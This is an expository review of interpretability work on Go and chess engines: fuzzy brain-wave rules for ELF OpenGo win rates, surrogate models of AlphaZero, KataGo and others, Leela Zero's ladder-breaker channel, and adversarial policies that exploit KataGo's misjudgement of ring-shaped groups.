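Here xᵢ(t) is the position of particle i after t steps, and vᵢ(t) is its velocity, the size and direction of its last step. The best position this particle has found is pᵢ, and the best any particle has found is g. The inertia weight w determines how much of the previous step the particle repeats. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pull towards the two best positions, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1.

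The brain-wave paper uses 20 particles, 3,000 generations, w = 0 and c₁ = c₂ = 2. Suppose one corner of a fuzzy set is at 3.0 in a particle's current position, 3.4 in its own best position and 4.0 in the swarm's best. If r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is 0.25, the corner moves by 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.9, to 3.9. If both random numbers were 1, it would move to 5.8, past both best positions. These overshoots let the swarm reach values that no particle has held.

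With w = 0, a particle has no inertia. When it finds a new best position for the whole swarm, xᵢ, pᵢ and g are all the same, so its next step is zero. It stays there until another particle finds a better position. With some inertia, it would keep moving in the direction that had just led to an improvement.

The paper describes the search space as seven-dimensional, with one dimension for each variable, but the 20 fuzzy sets have four corners each, or 80 in total. The search steps can also put corners in the wrong order. In the 2018 paper, Lee and colleagues sort each variable's corners from lowest to highest, assign them to the sets in groups of four, and swap the numbers on either side of each border so that neighbouring sets overlap.

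"Best" means the lowest mean squared error between the rules' outputs and ELF OpenGo's win rates. The group had reason to expect a good fit from particle swarm optimization, because it had reached a lower error than the genetic algorithm on 400 simulated pupil records in *Ontology-based Fuzzy Markup Language Agent for Student and Robot Co-Learning* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2018).

### Ten games that overlap

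The data come from ten games played by two professionals, Yi-Hsiu Lee and Hirofumi Ohashi, and two amateurs, Lu-An Lin and Yu-Hao Huang. Some played alone against an engine, some had an engine as a partner, and in two games the professionals played each other.

The games are not independent. Games 2, 6 and 7 repeat the first 88 moves of game 4, which lasted about 110 moves. Games 2 and 6 also have the same players, colours and winner, so they may be one game recorded twice, once from each player's headset.

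The paper mentions no held-out games. It seems to report results for the same ten games it used for tuning, although the group had set aside test data in both of its 2018 papers and in the genetically tuned system. A held-out set would have to include all four overlapping games or none of them. If only game 6 were held out, the rules would already have been tuned on ELF OpenGo's win rates for its first 88 positions.

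With so few players, tuning could also fit the rules to individual people. Huang, for example, lost both his games. If his signals happened to fluctuate more than the others', tuning could link large fluctuations to low win rates, and the rules would then fail for another player whose signals fluctuate as much.

The paper also does not state whether the rules always estimate the win rate of the player wearing the headset or switch sides with every move. In games 9 and 10, Lin played White and lost according to the list of games, but played Black, the winning colour, according to the text.

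### "Semantic accuracy"

The paper reports its result as "semantic accuracy" before and after learning, in a bar chart covering each game and all the games together. According to the text, the system performs well after learning in most of the games, with game 2 as the exception. The text gives no percentages and does not define semantic accuracy.

The rules output a number, so measuring their accuracy requires deciding when that number matches ELF OpenGo's win rate. Since the group wanted to describe the win rate in words, two numbers probably match if the same word describes both. With the original sets, the best word is Very Low for win rates below 0.375, Low up to 0.55, High up to 0.75 and Very High above that. An output of 0.56 would therefore match a win rate of 0.74 but not one of 0.54.

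A system that always gave the same output could do well on this measure. ELF OpenGo's win rate for Black is Low in thirteen of the first fifteen records that Lee and colleagues print for the genetically tuned system, so a constant output of 0.46 would have a semantic accuracy of 87% on those records.

Learning also changes the output's fuzzy sets. If the group used the new sets to score the tuned rules, "Low" had a different meaning in each of the two measurements. Widening a set could then raise the accuracy without bringing any output closer to the engine's win rate.

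Even a well-defined improvement would not show that the brain-wave data helped, because the simulation number and top-move rate might explain all of it. The group could have tested this by tuning the rules again without the four brain-wave inputs, or with brain waves from a different game. If the error stayed the same, the headset would be unnecessary.

### What ELF OpenGo receives

If the brain waves did improve the fit on new games and new players, we would learn something interesting about Go players, but nothing about how ELF OpenGo evaluates a position.

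The input to the engine's network is a description of the board. In AlphaGo Zero, on which ELF OpenGo's search is based, it consists of 17 grids of zeros and ones, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. Sixteen of them mark each player's stones in the current position and the seven before it, and the last one indicates whose turn it is. ELF OpenGo's input is of the same kind and has no place for the player's stress. The connection between the two looks like this:

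```
                  +--> ELF OpenGo's network and search --> win rate
board position ---+
                  +--> player's view of the game --> stress --> headset
```

The position affects both the win rate and the player's brain waves, so the two can be correlated without either causing the other. The paper attributes Lin's stress to the bad position her partner had put her in. But the professional Lee was also under high stress in the last few moves before he won a game, so the correlation may not have the same direction for every player.

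A player's state can affect later win rates, but only through the moves they play. After Lee misheard the robot in game 4, his side's win rate fell because of where he put the stone. ELF OpenGo would have given the same estimate if he had played there on purpose.

In a made-up example, ELF OpenGo gives the player a win rate of 0.2 in half of the positions (the bad ones) and 0.8 in the other half (the good ones). A professional's stress changes sharply in 90% of the bad positions and 10% of the good ones. The best rules for this player output 0.26 after a sharp change and 0.74 otherwise. They identify the player who is ahead 90% of the time, with an R² of 0.64. If the headset is worn instead by a beginner who often can't tell who is winning, stress might change sharply in 60% of the bad positions and 40% of the good ones. With the same rules and the same positions, R² falls to −0.32, which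 is worse than always answering 0.5. The engine is the same in both cases, and the first score was higher because the professional was better at judging positions.

A rule such as "if stress changes sharply, the win rate is low" can't be a step in the engine's reasoning, however well it fits, because the engine doesn't use the player's brain waves. A loud noise in the room might change the rules' output, but it would not change ELF OpenGo's win rate. The engine can also analyse the game years later, when there is no player to measure.

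The group's data would allow a similar test. In game 6, Lee repeated moves he already knew from game 4, without the pressure of finding them. The engine should give nearly the same win rates for the first 88 positions in both games. If his brain waves differed between the games, the rules' outputs could differ too, and that difference would measure how much the outputs depend on the player's situation rather than the board.

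ELF OpenGo takes neither brain waves nor Darkforest's numbers as input. But Darkforest calculates its numbers from the stones, and the genetically tuned rules use them to estimate the win rate. A researcher can therefore add a stone and see whether this estimate changes as ELF OpenGo's does. Testing the brain-wave rules this way requires a person to see the new stone and react to it.

### A system meant for learners

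The stated aim of *PFML-based Semantic BCI Agent for Game of Go Learning and Prediction* was to observe how players' brain waves vary and use them, together with the engine's data, to describe the win rate of each move in words. The larger goal was a better online learning environment for students, with robots and other devices, rather than an explanation of the engine. The abstract of a follow-up paper, *Intelligent agent for real-world applications on robotic edutainment and humanized co-learning*, also describes observing "the relationship" between brain waves and win rates, which is a question about correlation.

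The 2019 paper acknowledges weaknesses in the method and suggests collecting more brain-wave data and adding "explainable intelligence" to the platform. *Intelligent IRT Robot and Humans Co-Learning on Education and Learning Applications*, a later article by Lee, Wang and colleagues, also recommends trying other headsets to make the indicators more accurate. By then the group was using the same five indicators to infer how people felt while listening to songs, and a robot showed the inferred feeling on its face.

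Inferring a player's feelings is a more natural use of a headset than estimating the win rate. During a game on the group's platform, ELF OpenGo can calculate the win rate directly, while the player's state of mind is unknown. The group has proposed a robot that times its hints by the player's brain activity. It would need rules that work in the opposite direction, using the win rate as one of the inputs to estimate the player's need for help. The group could test such rules by giving some hints at the moments the rules select and others at random moments, then comparing how much the players learn.

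## Surrogates of game-playing networks whose fidelity was tested

None of the Tainan group's rules takes the stones as input. Other researchers have built simpler models that take the board position as input, and have tested them against the programs they imitate in Go, chess and dozens of other board games. Some of these tests are much stricter than those in the fuzzy papers, but in one case a close match may result from the method and be little evidence about the network.

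### Splitting a Go network's output into the effects of stones

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studied KataGo's value network without its search. The surrogate is a sum in which each term corresponds to a particular set of stones on the board.

The sum works with White's log-odds of winning, v = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's win rate for White. An even game has v = 0, and v = 1 corresponds to a win rate of 0.73. To find the effect of a set of stones S, Zhou and colleagues remove its stones in every possible combination and record the network's output each time. The effect is

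I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here v(T) is the output when only the stones in T remain, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones in the two sets. One of the paper's sets contains stones 1, 3 and 8, which gives eight terms:

I(1,3,8) = v(1,3,8) − v(1,3) − v(1,8) − v(3,8) + v(1) + v(3) + v(8) − v(none)

With invented outputs, the calculation looks like this:

| Stones left on the board | Network's output v | Effect of this set |
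|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1, 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 3, 8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 3, 8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

With all three stones in place, White's advantage is 1.2. Smaller sets of these stones account for 0.4 of it, and the other 0.8 appears only when all three are present. Two white stones that together trap a black one could produce this effect, since removing any of the three ends the trap.

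Other patterns need only one of several stones. If any of three stones would connect a weak group to safety, White gets the full benefit from just one of them. Describing this with effects of the first kind ("AND" effects) takes seven terms, one for each non-empty subset. Zhou and colleagues therefore add "OR" effects, which describe it with one. Their method divides the network's output between AND and OR effects to minimize the total size of all the effects.

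### Which part of the match holds by construction

The effects in the table add up to 1.2, the network's output for the full board, and they also add up correctly for every smaller board. With only stones 1 and 3, for example, the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5. This would happen with any eight outputs, even random ones, because the formula only rewrites them as eight effects. An exact match from the full set of effects is therefore no evidence that the network evaluates positions by recognising patterns of stones.

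The testable claim is that a few effects are enough to approximate the network's evaluation. Zhou and colleagues generated positions by having KataGo play itself, chose five white and five black stones in each, and treated the rest as a fixed background. Ten stones have 1,024 subsets, so the network had to evaluate 1,024 boards for each position. A hundred stones would require about 10³⁰ evaluations. Across 50 positions, more than 90% of the effects were small. About 100 to 250 per position were "salient", meaning larger than 15% of the largest effect.

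So 100 to 250 numbers replace 1,024 outputs. That is a useful reduction if the match is close, but it is still a long list for ten stones in one position, and each new position needs a new list. The 144 fuzzy rules of 2019, by contrast, apply to every position.

Removing stones also creates boards that rarely occur in real games, where both sides have about the same number of stones. On lopsided boards the network's output levels off, which produces many large effects that involve most of the ten stones. Zhou and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting a correction that depends on the difference in stone numbers. The effects become simpler, but they describe the corrected score instead of the network's own.

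Zhou and colleagues plot the network's outputs and the errors of their approximation, and conclude that the approximation matches the network well. How closely it matches is unclear, because they give no overall error figure and the plot averages the errors of 50 neighbouring boards, which can hide large individual errors.

A more serious problem is that the printed formula for the approximation adds up all the effects, not just the salient ones. Before calculating the effects, the method may change each output by up to 0.38 to allow for noise, which is enough to turn a win rate of 0.50 into 0.59. If the plot follows the printed formula, this allowance is the only source of error in reproducing the corrected score, and the match would be about as good for any network. If the plot uses only the salient effects, it tests whether a few are enough, though on the same 1,024 boards used to calculate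 them.

### What professional players made of the patterns

A learner can't study 200 effects per position, so Zhou and colleagues looked for small combinations of stones that recur in several sets. For example, stones 1, 3 and 8 form one set and also belong to the sets {1, 3, 8, 9} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 8}. The combination receives a share of each set's effect equal to the fraction of the set's stones it contains: all of the first, three quarters of the second and three fifths of the third. With guidance from professional players, they marked 50 such combinations and calculated their values.

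Some values matched the players' judgement. In one position, adding a particular white stone to a combination lowered the combination's value for White, and the players also thought that stone was a poor move. In another, the network gave a higher value to a stone that protected four others than to one the players thought contributed little.

The players could not explain some other values. For example, in a third position, stones 6, 7 and 8 together were worth 1.00 to White, but replacing stone 8 with stone 3 changed the value to −1.15, an advantage for Black.

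Zhou and colleagues present such conflicts as new insights into Go, but the conflicts could also result from the unnatural boards or from how the method divides the output among the sets. To find out, one could have KataGo play on from similar positions with and without the pattern. The agreements are weak evidence too, because the players were co-authors of the paper and had seen the values before they interpreted them.

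### Piece values and AlphaZero's evaluation

Chess offers an easier starting point than Go, because programmers have already written formulas for many of the concepts that human players use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used such concepts to predict the output of AlphaZero's value network, which runs from −1 to 1. Their model is

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

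where each c is a concept, each w is its weight, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

In the simplest version, the concepts are the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games and held out another 30,000. They repeated this at many stages of AlphaZero's training, which used only games it played against itself. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values beginners learn: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

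A second version uses six scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. Material starts to matter for AlphaZero's evaluation at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) at about 32,000. Control of space has a small weight, and the imbalance between the two sides' pieces contributes almost nothing.

These two models are the closest chess counterpart to the fuzzy rules for ELF OpenGo's win rate. They estimate the engine's evaluation from a few named inputs, using weights that anyone can read. But the main text gives only the weights, not how closely the models match AlphaZero on the held-out positions. Sensible weights don't establish a close match, because a queen could come out at nine times the value of a pawn even if the piece counts explained only a fifth of the variation in AlphaZero's evaluation.

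The paper's fidelity scores measure predictions in the opposite direction, from AlphaZero's network to human concepts. Each of the network's 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, and McGrath and colleagues looked for a linear formula that predicts a concept from a few of them. For Stockfish 8's total evaluation, R² on held-out positions was above 0.75 from the tenth layer on, once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. This shows that the network contains much of the information in Stockfish's evaluation, but not that adding Stockfish's concepts together reproduces AlphaZero's evaluation.

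The training positions came from a pool of 100,000 games, about one per game on average, which means few test positions can have closely resembled a training position. The journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) also describes three baselines: predicting the concept from the raw board, predicting it from an untrained network, and predicting random numbers instead of a concept. For many concepts the first two scored low, and the third scored zero everywhere. The concepts were easier to extract from the trained network than from the board.

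### Where the chess predictions fail

McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of test positions, about 15, with the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation. In 12 of them, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens.

Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation formula doesn't need to account for the next few moves. AlphaZero's network does, because its search can stop halfway through an exchange. Examining a dozen bad predictions was enough to reveal this difference, which the R² of 0.75 didn't show. The Tainan group could likewise have examined the positions where its rules were furthest from ELF OpenGo's win rate.

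Some concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, were hard to predict. Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues point out that even accurate prediction establishes only a correlation, since the network may contain something that usually accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself.

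AlphaZero's network may encode some concepts that have no human name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted new concepts from the network and taught them to four grandmasters.

### Trees that play in place of the original

In *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2023) tested their surrogates by having them play. The originals were policies for 43 board games, including Go, chess and Hex. They learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, but they are not neural networks. Each policy has a list of up to 852 weighted local patterns, such as "next to an enemy piece". It adds up the weights of the patterns that match a move to get a score z, and plays the move with probability proportional to eᶻ.

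Hundreds of overlapping patterns are hard to interpret, so Soemers and colleagues fitted decision trees to the policies. A tree tests whether a move matches one pattern, then another, until it reaches an output. With a depth limit of 5, it contains at most 31 patterns and tests any move against at most five of them. Some trees estimate the score z. Others give simpler outputs, such as whether a move is in the best quarter of the legal moves, the worst quarter or the half in between.

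The trees that estimate z played nearly as well as the full policies. Trees with simpler answers are easier for a person to read, but they usually played somewhat worse.

Soemers and colleagues also used the trees to guide a tree search, with one second per move, in the 30 larger games. The opponent was the same search without guidance:

| Guide | Patterns used | Mean win rate | Median win rate |
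|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Tree of depth 3 | up to 7 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tree of depth 5 | up to 31 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Tree of depth 10 | possibly all | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Full policy | up to 852 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

On average, a tree with seven patterns was a better guide than the policy it imitated, although the two had the same median. This is probably because checking fewer patterns leaves more time to search. Playing strength is a poor measure of fidelity, because a tree that wins more games than the original must differ from it in some way, and one that wins equally often may still choose different moves. Soemers and colleagues don't report how often the trees and the policies agree on a move. They also combine the results of all 30 games, so there is no separate figure for Go.

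Soemers and colleagues examined some trees by hand. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, one tree sensibly recommends moves that stop two enemy pieces from linking up. Another begins by strongly discouraging any move in the second row from the edge. The researchers know of no strategic reason for this and suspect that it comes from weak play during training. The rule may describe the policy correctly and still be bad advice, so anyone who wants to learn a game from a faithful surrogate also needs the original network to play well.

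### Testing rules on near misses

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) contains the strictest recent test of readable rules. They look for yes-or-no statements about the board that explain why an engine prefers one move to another. For each of 100 chess positions, Stockfish 18 plays out several continuations of its best move and of a weaker one. A good rule should be true of the positions in which the best move's advantage remains and false of those that follow the weaker move.

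Many superficial rules pass that test. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the two groups but explains little about why one side is better. Press and Golubev therefore add a third group of near misses. These continuations start with the best move, but the player later makes a mistake and loses the advantage. The resulting boards look much like the good ones and still have a Black pawn on d6.

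Each rule is scored on 24 positions that were not used to find or choose it, eight from each of three groups. Its score is its lowest accuracy on any group, so a rule that gets all 16 ordinary positions right but all eight near misses wrong scores 0.

The BinProp method prompts a language model to write each rule as a short program. It tries the rule on 200,000 positions, half clearly good for the player to move and half clearly bad, and gives the result to the model, which then proposes another rule. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. BinProp keeps a rule if this gap is more than one percentage point and the rule doesn't overlap too much with a better one. After 100 proposals, BinProp had kept between 11 and 44 chess rules from each of the eight language models. For each test position, it picks up to three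 rules that fit eight example boards.

Press and Golubev repeated the experiment in Go with KataGo as the engine. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced the best BinProp rules in both games:

| Game | Engine | Fable 5 asked directly | Fable 5 with BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 18 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Go | KataGo | 0.159 | 0.314 |

When asked directly for Go rules, the models often gave ones tied to fixed points on the board, such as a rule that required three black stones on a particular segment. The BinProp rules are more general. One estimates territory from the density of nearby stones, and another compares how many stones each player has in groups with only one or two liberties. A Go player could check both rules on the board.

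BinProp is clearly better than asking directly, but its scores are low. Random guessing would average about 0.35, because the score is the lowest of three accuracies, each measured on only eight boards. The best rules in both games score below that. Random guessing has an advantage because it can give different answers for two similar boards, while a rule about shapes usually gives the same answer for a good position and its near miss. But a player needs to tell the two apart, and most of the rules can't do so reliably.

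The ideas that matter also change from position to position. When Press and Golubev always used the rules with the largest gaps, without checking them against the example boards, the score of one model, Qwen3.5, fell from 0.178 to 0.016. This suggests that one short list of rules is unlikely to explain an engine well.

Press and Golubev also built a surrogate in the usual sense. It estimates Stockfish's evaluation by adding the weights of whichever of its ten chess rules are true. They fitted many surrogates, each with different rules, and tested whether each one ranked a continuation of Stockfish's best move above a continuation of a weaker one. Surrogates whose rules had higher near-miss scores on the 24 positions agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66, so the score seems to measure something relevant to fidelity.

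The evidence that people find the rules more helpful is weaker. Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, so the players may have had no real preference. Press and Golubev also say that their score doesn't test whether a rule reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

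Singh, Wen and Medicherla (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested rules for individual neurons inside a small network that predicts legal moves in Othello. They fitted a decision tree to each of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, and for 913 of them the tree had an R² above 0.7. They then switched off the neurons that the trees linked to a particular pattern. Predictions of legal moves along that pattern worsened about five to ten times as much as predictions for other patterns. This is evidence that the network uses those neurons as the trees describe. However, OthelloGPT is far simpler than a strong Go engine, and more than half of the neurons in that layer had no tree with an R² above 0.7.

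### What the tests of the fuzzy systems lacked

The Tainan group held out whole games when it tuned its 2019 rules with a genetic algorithm, a stricter separation than McGrath and colleagues used, but it reported no fidelity score on those games. It reported none on new games for its other two systems either. None of the three systems had a baseline scored in the same way, whereas McGrath and colleagues used the raw board as a baseline and Press and Golubev used direct prompting.

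The group also did not test the fuzzy systems on near misses. Records 11 and 14 of the Wellington data would make a good test, because Darkforest rates them almost equally and ELF OpenGo does not. The group could have collected every such pair in the test games and counted how often the rules' output fell when ELF OpenGo's did.

Finally, the group did not change the board to see whether the rules and the engine respond to the same stones. Zhou and colleagues' formula could test this by measuring how the same ten stones affect ELF OpenGo's win rate and the combined output of Darkforest and the rules. If the largest effects came from different stones, the two systems would reach similar win rates for different reasons. The test would require 1,024 searches per position with each engine, which is feasible for a handful of positions.

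## What Go networks were found to compute: ladders and encircling groups

A faithful account of a Go engine has to explain why adding or moving a single stone can reverse its judgement of a position. Researchers have studied this closely for ladders, which are forced chases that a distant stone can decide, and for ring-shaped groups, which even very strong engines often rate as safe just before losing them.

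### How a ladder works

In this corner of the board, X marks Black's stones and O marks White's. The numbers give the order of the next moves, and Black plays the odd-numbered moves.

```
     C  D  E  F  G
17   .  X  X  .  .
16   X  O  2  3  .
15   .  1  4  6  7
14   .  .  5  8  .
```

Move 1 leaves the white stone at D16 with one liberty, so Black threatens to capture it. White extends to E16, which gives the group two liberties. Black fills one of them with move 3, White extends again, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board. White never gets more than two liberties. If the rest of the board is empty, the chase ends in the opposite corner, where Black captures 30 stones with move 59.

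Now suppose that White already has a stone at Q4, twelve columns right of D16 and twelve rows below it. Move 46 connects the fleeing group to that stone and gives it three liberties. Black can fill only one at a time, so White escapes, and Black's stones along the path are left weak and scattered. Go players call such a stone a ladder breaker. It makes move 1 a mistake, although the reason isn't visible on the board until 45 moves later.

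### ELF OpenGo learned ladders slowly

Human beginners understand ladders after a few examples. Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions from games that an early version of the program had played on a server for Go programs. They rotated and mirrored each position to get eight variants, and tracked how often the network made a ladder mistake as training went on.

The network's ladder play generally improved while the learning rate (the size of the adjustments in training) stayed constant, got worse when the researchers lowered it, and then recovered. The network still made ladder mistakes late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move helped but did not eliminate them.

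The network's ladder play kept changing even after the share of professional players' moves that it predicted had levelled off at about 46%, after 125,000 of the 1.5 million training steps. A general measure of its play like this one would not have shown these changes.

Tian and colleagues suspect that the type of network is the cause. ELF OpenGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. They think such a network memorises particular ladders instead of learning the general pattern. Facebook AI Research's announcement of the results (2019) adds that each extra length of ladder probably requires extra training. This is plausible, but the published results combine ladders of all lengths, so they don't test it.

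Search can't easily make up for the network's weakness, because it has to find a long series of correct moves. If it chose the right move 90% of the time, it would follow all 46 moves to the breaker at Q4 in less than 1% of attempts. A person can skip most of this work by following the diagonal by eye to see whether a stone is in the way.

### How Leela Zero recognises a ladder breaker

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) looked for the part of Leela Zero's network that responds to ladder breakers. Like ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero receives only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is. KataGo would have been a less interesting choice because a separate program works out ladders and gives the answers to KataGo's network.

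The strongest Leela Zero network has 40 layers with 256 channels each. A channel is a 19-by-19 grid of numbers, one for each point on the board. Du created 50 pairs of boards, in which one board had a ladder breaker and the other did not, and recorded the probability that the policy network gave to the move that continues the ladder. On average, it was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. (These are averages of the logarithms, converted back to probabilities.)

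To find out which channels cause this drop, Du used a method called activation patching:

1. Run the network on the board with the breaker and save the numbers in its channels.
2. Run it on the matching board without the breaker, but replace the numbers in some channels with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the probability of the ladder move falls.

The effect of a patch is

(log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

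where p_without and p_with are the normal probabilities without and with a breaker. An effect of 0 means that the patched channels make no difference, and an effect of 1 means that they account for the whole drop.

Patching channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%. Applied to the average probabilities, this corresponds to a fall from 39.7% to about 5.6%, even though the board has no breaker. The channel with the next largest effect had an effect of only 15.7%, or a fall to 27%. The patch to channel 118 replaces 1,805 numbers, about 0.05% of those in the network's channels.

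This is evidence of cause because Du changed the channel while keeping the board the same. A correlation between a channel and ladder breakers would have been weaker evidence. For example, some channels seemed to play out the ladder move by move, but Du found that they had no causal role in the network's judgement. Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics rather than an internal search. Other networks may work differently. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports that the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents future moves, and that its output depends on them in some positions.

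Du's account of ladders is incomplete. Channel 118 responds to possible breakers but does not detect ladders. When Du moved a black stone to remove the ladder, the move probabilities changed completely, while channel 118 stayed nearly the same. Some other part of the network must detect the ladder. Du also traced how earlier channels produce the signal in channel 118, but the 154 components identified this way reproduced only about 40% of the channel's effect.

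The main experiment covers ladders in one of four diagonal directions. Follow-up work suggests that each of the other three has a similar channel. Du also used only two starting lengths, because the network was much worse at judging shorter and longer ladders. The results concern the policy network without search, so they do not explain a win rate.

Du studied how the network stores its estimate of who is winning, and found the information spread over the board in checkerboard patterns. Information about passing was mostly along the top edge, with a smaller contribution from the third row from the bottom. From this, Du predicted that the network would be more likely to pass in a position with good moves in that row than in the same position rotated. The probability of passing was two to three times as high. Rotating the board makes no difference in Go, so neither a player nor an account based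 only on sensible Go concepts would have predicted this.

### Groups that form a ring

A group is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. Groups without two eyes can be captured, including ring-shaped ones.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo. It learned by playing against KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked that trick and trained again, they got a second attacker that exploits KataGo's weakness with encircling groups. Training this one took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

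The attacker starts by building a group that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't take them. The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. It still beat KataGo in most games:

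| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are uncertain by 11 or 12 percentage points either way, but more search clearly does not solve the problem. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players in normal games.

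During most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. This estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring. In some games, it swings back and forth several times before it finally indicates a loss.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

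ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero have the same weakness. Without any training against them, the attacker won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo and 6.1% against Leela Zero. It was still planning for KataGo's replies, so these low rates don't show that the two engines judge rings correctly. Wang and colleagues report that human players have used the attack successfully against both.

### Why a ring might look safe

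In a comment on Du's study, KataGo's developer, David Wu, wrote that he suspects the networks count eyes by passing partial counts from one part of a group to the next. In a ring, a count can travel round and be added again, so that a group with less than two eyes appears to have several. Since groups with two or more eyes almost never die in the training games, the network would then rate the ring as almost certainly safe. Wu considers this explanation more likely than not to be roughly right. He had seen the same misjudgement in four independently trained engines.

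Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside KataGo by comparing a position that contained a ring with one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The network's internal numbers were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests that these channels may be involved, but the researchers did not patch them as Du had patched channel 118, so the evidence of cause is weaker. Neither experiment tests Wu's idea about eyes.

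### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from hand-made ring positions. At first these were 0.08% of its practice games, but they were enough to stop the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network using just 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

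Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from this programme and two other repairs. One of these alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant points directly. The researchers then trained attackers against each repaired engine:

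| Repair | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*. All five results come from attacks on rings, but the rows involve different attackers, so they can't be used to rank the repairs.

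The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in most games. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096. The new attacks differed from the old ones in the size and position of the ring or in the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the variants about equally well. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle.

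Wu gives a reason for this in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. A ring can have a large eye, a small eye or none, the group inside can be alive or dead, and each group can have a different number of liberties. These features combine in an enormous number of ways, and rings are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself. KataGo trains on many ordinary fights, but little of what it learns from them carries over to rings.

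Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. An attacker won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network, at 512 simulations, by getting it to give away two stones in a position where the superko rule then forbids it to recapture. Superko bans moves that repeat an earlier position. Wu found that the network's output in these positions did not change under different versions of the rule, even though KataGo receives information about superko as an input and the rule decides the result.

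### The position in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the problem was still a standard example of the limits of Go engines. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes and the attacks on KataGo as imperfections of programs trained in this way.

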